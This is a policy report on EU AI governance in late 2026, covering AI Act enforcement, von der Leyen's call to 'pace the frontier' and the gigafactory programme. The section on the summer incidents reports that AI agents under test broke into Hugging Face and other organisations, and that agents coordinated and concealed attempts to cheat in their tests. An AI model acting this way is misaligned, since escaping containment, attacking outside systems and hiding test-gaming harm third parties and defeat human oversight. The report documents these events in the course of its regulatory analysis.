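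Even without a penalty, developers had reason to report. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a company's newest models off the market in an evening, and developers probably remembered this when the task force asked for reports. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, also said the government would not rely on companies' word and might use outside auditors together with existing law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The AI Office can't apply as much informal pressure, but its written rules specify in advance what a company must report and how large the penalty for not reporting could be.

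Software flaws reported in the United States need not be reported to Europe. Since July an American group has brought AI developers together with operators of essential services to share the software flaws that advanced models find, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The group aims to protect services that Americans rely on, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Boston but hear of a flaw only when the software's maker publishes a fix. The European reporting duty likewise covers reports to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU, but not to their counterparts in Washington or London.

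### "Pace the frontier"

In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen argued that development of the most advanced models should slow down. She borrowed the phrase "pace the frontier" from an essay Amodei had published the week before. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported his call.

Von der Leyen was most worried about two dangers. She said that models under development would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale, and that hostile countries would soon have them. She was also worried about models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) gives a full account of her proposals. She would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. The EU would also work with Canada, the United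 Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification of claims about models, early warning and AI security. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was in the chamber as her guest.

She did not propose a law, a limit on computing power or a deadline for slowing down. The Reuters report *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (Business Standard, 2026) describes the speech as support for a pause, but she spoke of a slower pace.

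It is unclear whether the meeting with the laboratories has taken place. Later in September OpenAI held back a model, Astra 6.1, after it failed the company's internal safety tests, but there is no sign that the EU was involved in that decision. Trump, by contrast, promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that EU leaders discussed the subject at their summit on 13 November.

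Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the idea. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The EU can fine those companies or keep a model off its market, but neither measure stops them from training the next one. This objection would defeat a European order to slow down, but it is weaker against von der Leyen's proposal to help companies that already wanted to slow down. Each of these companies fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down alone. An agreement between competitors to delay releases could look like a cartel, but the Commission enforces EU competition law and could at least clarify what they may agree to. Common tests would also help each company check that the others were keeping to the agreement.

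American officials and some technology executives object that China would gain from a slowdown. Kupor argued that adversaries would keep advancing whatever the United States decided. As a rough calculation, suppose the best Chinese models are nine months behind, which was Tom's Hardware's estimate of the effect of tighter chip rules. If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress while Chinese developers made twelve, and the lead would shrink to three months. The loss might be smaller, because some Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones and would have less to learn from. But the lead would still shrink, and a longer slowdown could end it, unless China slowed down too.

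Other critics doubted von der Leyen's judgement or her consistency. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the head of the Commission repeat an AI company's rhetoric almost word for word, as Soares and Jahangir report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital laws. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed her directness but wanted clear red lines and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. His criticism is the most practical, because people meeting to discuss pacing can decide little until someone says which abilities should make a developer stop.

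### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The EU has little influence over China's willingness to slow down, and the United States and China, the two governments that could settle the matter, were talking without it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

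Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Other countries therefore have only Bessent's description and can't tell whether Beijing understood "take part" the same way.

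Europe could still benefit from the dialogue. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, a working channel would let Washington explain before Beijing took it for an attack. A crisis between the two would also affect European trade and security. Real limits on both sides would answer much of the objection that a slowdown only helps China. But the EU is not a party to the dialogue, so it has no right to information from the channel and no say in what the guardrails cover. Washington and Beijing could, for instance, agree on military AI and leave out the hacking of civilian networks, the first danger in von der Leyen's speech.

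## The EU enforces its AI law on American developers, August to December 2026

The United States and China can discuss AI without the EU, but American developers that sell their models in Europe have to follow the AI Act. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Four months later it was reportedly preparing its first formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was using both companies' models.

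### The duties of developers

A developer's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training its model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. This higher threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

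All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain the model's cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

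Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. At least one duty therefore begins during development, before release, which matters for the later dispute about models under test.

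### What the code of practice adds

The Act describes these duties in general terms. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives developers a more detailed way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists more than 20 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. None of the main Chinese developers is on the list.

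Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still obey the Act itself, and Lawfare expects companies that don't sign to receive more requests for information and to have to answer in more detail. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

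The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission does make refusal inconvenient, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could stay in the European market without signing.

Martino Lena points out that the code names the stages at which developers must disclose something but mostly lets them decide what is relevant. OpenAI, for example, reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour as a safeguard. A regulator might have preferred to wait, but the code sets no common standard for how much monitoring is enough.

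### What the Commission can now do

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to take corrective measures and, in the worst case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

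The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. Access for an evaluation can include the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the company can't learn which tests its model has to pass. In principle, these are stronger rights than ENISA has as an invited user of Mythos 5.

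In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. In theory, this would let it act almost as quickly as the US Commerce Department did in June. But unlike that department's letter to Anthropic, a European order would need at least provisional evidence that the developer had broken the law.

A developer can also avoid a formal finding against it by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. Lawfare describes a procedure, similar to one in competition law, in which the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and then close the matter.

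The AI Office may not have enough people to use all these powers. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that it added 38 people before enforcement began, but it has to supervise many developers, and each of the large ones employs far more engineers and lawyers. The outside experts help with the science, but few people are both qualified to evaluate a frontier model and independent of the company that made it.

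### The largest possible fine

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is that turnover, the limit is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

Lawfare puts the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, which is 3% of a yearly turnover of just over €300 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million applies instead, so a start-up with sales of €100 million could in theory have to pay 15% of them.

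The maximum fine is based on the previous year's sales, which benefits fast-growing developers. If a company's sales have tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of its current sales.

Fines will probably be much lower than the maximum. *Article 101* requires the European Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the code. The same 3% limit applies if a developer ignores a binding request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

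### The summer incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents, running on two OpenAI models, took part. A scientific panel backed by the United Nations counted about 1,200 agents communicating during the period it examined. Its brief, summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, found that agents had coordinated and concealed attempts to cheat in their tests. The panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents.

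Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 tests. Three versions of its Claude model, including Mythos 5, had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic said Claude had not escaped or deliberately tried to escape. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm helping it run the tests.

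The two companies therefore seem to have made different mistakes. OpenAI's test environment failed to hold agents that worked to get out, while Anthropic's models already had a connection they should not have had. That makes Anthropic's incidents easier to prevent, but its models still attacked real organisations during a supposedly contained test.

Both companies informed the Commission before they went public. European officials said at the end of July that once they knew more, they would decide whether to follow up more formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could not yet demand answers or impose a fine, but it would gain both powers within days.

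### From requests to planned proceedings

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks. In others, the office asked developers about model security, the use of outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

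On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, as well as attacks on European, American and Australian websites.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Legally, the Commission was collecting evidence, which it can do without opening proceedings, although press reports called this an investigation.

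The AI Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report has limited value unless developers also monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents.

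In early December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

| Step | What it means | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The developer must answer accurately | Sent to both companies; the Commission is assessing the replies |
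| Formal proceedings | The Commission starts a procedure that may end in a fine | Reportedly planned for December or January |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission explains the suspected breach, and the company gets at least 21 days to reply | None |
| Final decision | The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case | None |

The Commission had therefore not found that either company broke the law. Opening proceedings would not be such a finding either, because the Commission can close a case if it sees no grounds for a fine.

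### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Act may not apply to the incidents. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A related provision exempts models used only for scientific research.

The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. On this reading, the Act did not apply to a model that OpenAI was still testing, regardless of what the model did to Hugging Face.

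A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test itself, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example.

This interpretation fits the Act's purpose, which is partly to prevent loss of control. It would be strange if a developer had to guard against an agent escaping from a customer's computer but not from its own laboratory. The interpretation is harder to reconcile with the wording, because Article 2(8) makes the exemption depend on whether the developer has released the model, not on where the model's actions take effect. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American platform, and in November the AI Office was still asking which incidents had occurred in Europe.

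The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that the exemption does not apply when an agent attacks a live website. The companies could reply that real-world testing means a test that someone chose to run in the real world, not one that went wrong.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, for example to help its own engineers, even if no customer has access. Research and testing before any deployment would remain exempt. This argument would help the Commission only if OpenAI or Anthropic was already using the models for real work, or if the tests took place after such use began.

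The dates could matter especially for Anthropic. It gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so the exemption would be less likely to cover a test after that than one in the spring. Even then, Anthropic could argue that it had not yet put the model on the EU market, because ENISA did not obtain access until September.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could try to avoid part of the dispute by focusing on models the companies already sold in Europe. If a test showed that agents were likely to attack outside systems, the Commission could ask whether the developer had considered that danger in its released models. This case would be narrower, but the Commission would not have to treat the escaped model as a product.

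If the lawyers are right, the EU has little control over testing, a dangerous stage of development because safeguards are often incomplete. The Commission's interpretation closes that gap but creates uncertainty for developers. A company running a test in California might not know whether European law applied until its agent had reached a European server. The Court of Justice may have to decide, which could take years.

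### Can the EU sanction companies it depends on?

The Commission wants American developers to follow its rules, but it also wants their help finding software flaws. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a serious flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model needs only computing power to find one. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped working with ENISA, European defenders could lose one of their best ways of finding these flaws before attackers do.

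The EU's main advantage is its market, where American vendors receive most of what companies spend on software and cloud services. Leaving that market would usually cost a developer more than paying a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is less than a year's European sales for any developer that makes more than 3% of its sales in Europe. A developer that sells €20 billion worldwide, including €4 billion in the EU, would face a fine of at most €600 million but would lose €4 billion in sales every year if it left.

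Profit matters more than sales in deciding whether to leave the European market, and a developer would also count the continuing cost of compliance. But it can also keep selling its older models in Europe and hold back only the newest one, which costs much less than leaving altogether.

Apple did something similar in June 2026, when it launched an upgraded AI version of its assistant Siri, but not in the EU. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, Apple blamed privacy and security problems with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which requires Apple to make its products work with competitors' products. The Commission replied that the law did not prevent the launch and that it had refused Apple's request for an 18-month exemption.

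Long negotiations and the American export order caused ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5. The two cases show that Europeans can wait for American technology for several reasons, only some of which the Commission controls, but neither shows a frontier developer withholding a model because of the AI Act.

Keeping a model out of Europe would also leave some of the danger in place, because an agent under test in the United States can attack a European server even if Europeans can't buy the model. A strict rule that drove developers away could even reduce the AI Office's legal authority over them.

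Trade retaliation is a risk even if the developers cooperate. After the Commission announced in 2026 an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. Trump had already threatened tariffs in August 2025, so such threats do not always stop the Commission. However, €890 million is only about 0.3% of a turnover of €300 billion.

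American retaliation could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Higher tariffs on cars would hurt German manufacturers and their workers, and the German government might then press the Commission to go easier on OpenAI. This makes the EU's threat of enforcement less credible than the size of its market suggests. But Virkkunen noted that several US states were also investigating the incidents. Those investigations make it harder for Washington to present the European case simply as an attack on American companies.

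Supporters of strict enforcement consider delay the greater risk. In a letter before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, argued that voluntary openness was not enough and that the AI Office should examine models itself, according to Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza*.

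The Commission prefers to begin with dialogue, but its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it may still take formal action. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened its first proceedings against large platforms within months of gaining its powers under that law. None led to a fine in the first year, but companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission enforcing it.

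The choice of sanction affects how much the EU's dependence matters. Withdrawing a model from the market would hurt European users as well as the developer. A fine would leave the service running. Binding commitments could too, and they might be more useful if they required OpenAI and Anthropic to isolate their tests better and report escapes quickly. The companies have an incentive to offer commitments because a settlement would avoid a formal finding and a long court case, but they have less reason to offer much while they can plausibly argue that the Act doesn't cover their tests.

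## September to December 2026: whether to build frontier models or to use them

The EU would depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic if Europe had a frontier developer of its own, but training frontier models takes more money and compute than any European company has. The alternative is to focus on using AI well, whoever makes it, and to accept some risk of losing access. In the autumn of 2026 the Commission's statements supported both approaches, while its largest spending plan, for seven very large computing centres, fell behind schedule.

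### What von der Leyen said, and whether it fits together

In her annual speech of September 2025, Ursula von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence" and promised "massive" investment in gigafactories where start-ups could develop and train their next models, as quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Commission had been even more ambitious that April, when its plan for the gigafactories included references to frontier models with trillions of parameters and a possible path to artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people at most kinds of mental work, according to Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*.

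A year later, in her speech of 16 September 2026, she called on developers to "pace the frontier" and said Europe need not develop frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir consider this a major shift. The speech came three months after Washington had cut off Anthropic's models, a shock that had evidently not persuaded her that Europe must build its own.

Her emphasis changed again in November. Anews reported that, after EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, she said European AI companies would need €500 billion of investment, most urgently for highly advanced models and for chips and other hardware. On 30 November she warned in Brussels that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". According to Yeni Şafak, she also said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and needed to speed up.

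The statements of September and 30 November can both be true, because one is about who benefits from AI and the other is about who can cut off access to it. A Danish hospital might gain far more from an American model than the developer earns from the hospital, and still lose access overnight. The conflict is over how to spend the budget. If using frontier models is enough, the money should go to hospitals, factories and farms. An estimate of €500 billion that puts advanced models and hardware first is based on the assumption that using frontier models isn't enough.

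Her position is most consistent if she wants Europe to stay close enough to the frontier to have a fallback, without trying to lead. She has not said how close Europe would need to be, and the cost depends on that.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU already has a network of 19 AI factories, centres that give researchers and start-ups access to publicly funded supercomputers. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) also lists 13 smaller outposts, which help small companies free of charge. The most powerful supercomputer in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much AI capacity as 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit the EU uses to compare sites.

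A gigafactory would be at least three to four times as large as JUPITER. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, call for four medium sites with the capacity of at least 75,000 H100s each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. The total would be at least 600,000, or 25 times JUPITER. The sites would start with 220,000 between them, about a third of the total, and expand later.

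Groups of companies must build, finance and run the sites, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and its member countries promise to buy computing time there for five years. The EU will pay at most €500 million for a medium site and €1 billion for a large one, and never more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. A large site would therefore need almost €6 billion worth of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. The participating countries must at least match what the EU pays.

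Eighteen countries have joined. The Armenian news site Mitk.am put their pledges at about €3 billion in total, typically €100 million for a medium site or €200 million for a large one. Nine countries have pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for such a commitment.

To protect sovereignty, the tender says that European owners must control the company that coordinates each site, the core data must stay under EU law, and a European software system should be running within four years of opening. European chips are optional, and the Commission has signed letters of intent for hardware with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

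American cloud companies may also be among the main customers. Open Future points to a clause that lets them act as "anchor customers", whose large early orders make a site profitable. The clause also exempts the services they sell from most of the sovereignty conditions, though the operator must still screen who uses those services. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory are probably the ones whose dominance the project is supposed to reduce.

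The tender is also less suited to training a frontier model than the early plans suggested. If a public authority needs a single block of computing power for a very large training run, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it. A European developer could not count on having a whole site to itself for months.

### Missed deadlines and doubtful bidders

The Commission had expected four or five proposals for AI gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations, as Henna Virkkunen recalled in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But it did not open the tender until 30 July 2026, and by 22 October nobody had submitted a bid, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three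 weeks away and companies often bid at the last moment.

The repeated extensions are stronger evidence of trouble. The deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December, and then to 4 February 2027 for the medium sites, because countries needed more time to approve their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the large sites moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders time to prepare. Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and hoped that projects could begin within a year. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a site near Prague, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that a strategic project needs predictable rules and that another unexpected postponement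 looked unprofessional.

In early December, Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, citing the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, reported that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had withdrawn from a bid led by the German builder Hochtief. Other groups are still preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group with sites in four countries, a Spanish group around Telefónica and Santander, and a group that includes the French companies Orange and Iliad.

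The bidders worry most about finding customers. Industry experts quoted in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* said very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and about 70% of demand is for running finished ones. They also complained that the public share, which the Commission puts at 34%, applies only to the chips, not to buildings, staff or electricity.

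Deutsche Telekom opened a €1 billion AI centre in Munich in February 2026 and sold all its capacity within months to customers such as Siemens and Daimler Truck. But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion* that Germany needs a gigafactory and Deutsche Telekom does not. He feared that the EU would reserve up to 60% of a site for public authorities, which would leave much of it idle. That figure is hard to reconcile with the tender, which describes the public role as limited. The Munich centre shows that European companies will pay for AI computing in Europe, but it draws 12 megawatts, while a finished gigafactory would need at least 120.

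The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. The winners would have up to 18 months from signing a contract to begin operating, so a site contracted in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028.

### What is proposed and what is funded

The €500 billion is an estimate of what European AI companies need, mostly from private investors. Von der Leyen did not say over what period they would need it. She promised an "ambitious proposal" on funding. On 25 November the Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund as part of a draft law on quantum technology. The fund would buy shares in companies that work on AI, quantum computers and other critical technologies, instead of giving them grants or loans. Selling shares would suit young companies that need large sums for years before they make a profit.

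Virkkunen told reporters that the fund would start with about €50 billion. According to CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum to Close Gap*, the proposal does not include that number or any fixed budget, and only empowers the Commission to set up the fund. The EU would own it together with member countries and other investors. The Commission wants it to begin work in 2028, with the next long-term EU budget, so Parliament and the Council must first agree on the law and then on the money.

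| Source of money | Amount announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU purchases of computing time at gigafactories | Up to €5 billion | €1 billion committed, the rest depends on the budget from 2028 |
| National purchases | At least as much as the EU pays | About €3 billion pledged |
| Private investment in gigafactories | At least €20 billion | No contracts awarded |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | About €50 billion | Proposed, with no budget |

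Even the full €50 billion would be a tenth of von der Leyen's estimate, and it would have to cover other technologies as well as AI. A public fund can attract private money, but investors may hesitate for a long time while governments decide their own contributions, as happened with the gigafactories.

### One American developer against the whole programme

Anthropic's papers for its stock market listing allow a comparison, because they contain its total spending on compute. In the first half of 2026 this was $8.945 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The conversion below uses the rate of $1.15 to the euro implied by Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, and assumes that Anthropic spent the same amount in the second half of the year:

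yearly compute spending = 2 × $8.945 billion ÷ 1.15 ≈ €15.6 billion

- One gigafactory, at €4 billion to €5 billion, costs as much as Anthropic spends on compute in about three to four months.
- The whole programme, at €30 billion, equals just under two years of that spending.
- The public money committed to the first phase, €1 billion from the EU and the same from its member countries, equals less than seven weeks.

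The comparison probably makes Europe look better than it should, because it assumes no further growth in Anthropic's compute bill, which was nearly four times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. But it is also unfair to Europe, because Anthropic mostly rents its compute and has to pay again every year, whereas a gigafactory's owners can use their chips for several years. Spread over five years, the €30 billion comes to €6 billion a year, about two-fifths of Anthropic's bill. That excludes the gigafactories' electricity and staff, which rental prices normally include.

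Anthropic is also only one company. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that large American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026 alone, and calls the European programme 20 times smaller. At the same exchange rate it is about 17 times smaller, but the European money is spread over several years.

The gap will grow if Anthropic carries out its plans. The total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) is almost the same as von der Leyen's €500 billion for the whole European industry. Other estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion, because they count different contracts and include spending that the company could still avoid.

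### Mistral and the size of the gap

Mistral is the only European company that trains large general models near the frontier. In September 2025 it raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and ASML became a major shareholder (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). Anthropic spends about €1.7 billion on compute in roughly 40 days. The German companies Kaufmann lists, including Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha and Neura Robotics, mostly specialise in areas such as images, business software or robots.

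Mistral's Large 4 is roughly 27 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index (38 against 65), though this gap does not directly measure how many months or how much money it would take to catch up. Europe has also produced far fewer leading models, with two, counting the United Kingdom, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

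Mistral may be useful without closing this gap. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told Kaufmann that a European provider can compete on control of data and infrastructure, so the question is not whether Mistral can overtake the Americans soon. A model that scores 38 and that nobody can withdraw may be the better choice for a tax office that wants to sort letters, but probably not for a team looking for unknown flaws in a power company's software, since attackers may be using a stronger model.

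Open-weight models narrow the gap for users. A European company can close about a third of the gap between Large 4 and Fable 5.2 by running China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47, on its own servers, where nobody can withdraw the company's copy.

But the copy does not improve, so if the developer stopped publishing the parameters of new models, or if China forbade it from doing so, European users would be left with a model that fell further behind each month. They would also have to check a system whose training they know little about before trusting it with a ministry's files. Some governments would reject it for that reason, whatever the tests found. Chinese open models therefore work better as a reserve against an American cut-off than as a foundation for European independence.

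### The case for concentrating on industrial use

On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan that builds on Europe's strengths. He argues in The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag* that AI for the physical world needs engineering knowledge, industrial data and places to use it, and that Europe has all three. General models learn largely from public text, but records of how a turbine wears out or why a production line stops belong to the companies that run the equipment, and many of those companies are European.

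Snabe therefore wants the EU to invest in specialised industrial models rather than compete at any price with the most expensive American and Chinese ones. In an interview reported in Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, he said that industrial uses are worth more and cost less. If a model for predicting turbine faults fails, its makers also lose only a small fraction of what a failed frontier model would cost.

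The plan has ten initiatives for six fields: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It gives Europe 12 to 18 months to speed up. Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* explains that Snabe wants Europe to build enough capacity to still have a choice, rather than pursue every part of the AI stack. He would create a European centre for chip design and raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from less than 5% to 15% by 2030.

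That target is much harder to meet than the tripling of data centre capacity planned in the draft cloud law, because other countries are building too. Even if the world's compute only doubled by 2030, Europe's would have to grow at least sixfold. Better chips would add some compute to the same buildings, but they would in America and China as well.

The Commission has promised to study these recommendations. A public consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and von der Leyen will review progress in March, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would benefit from public support for industrial AI. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into his appointment after campaign groups complained, and he suspended several activities, including a seat on an advisory board for Google Cloud. His interest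 is a reason to ask smaller manufacturers whether they agree with the argument about industrial data, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The main weakness is that specialised products often run on general models. A farming assistant built on Claude would have stopped working in June if it used one of the two models that the US government restricted. Nicole Lemke of the research institute interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't need to win the race for scale, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its lead in applications. Industrial use can pay for that depth but doesn't automatically create it.

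### The case for a European frontier laboratory

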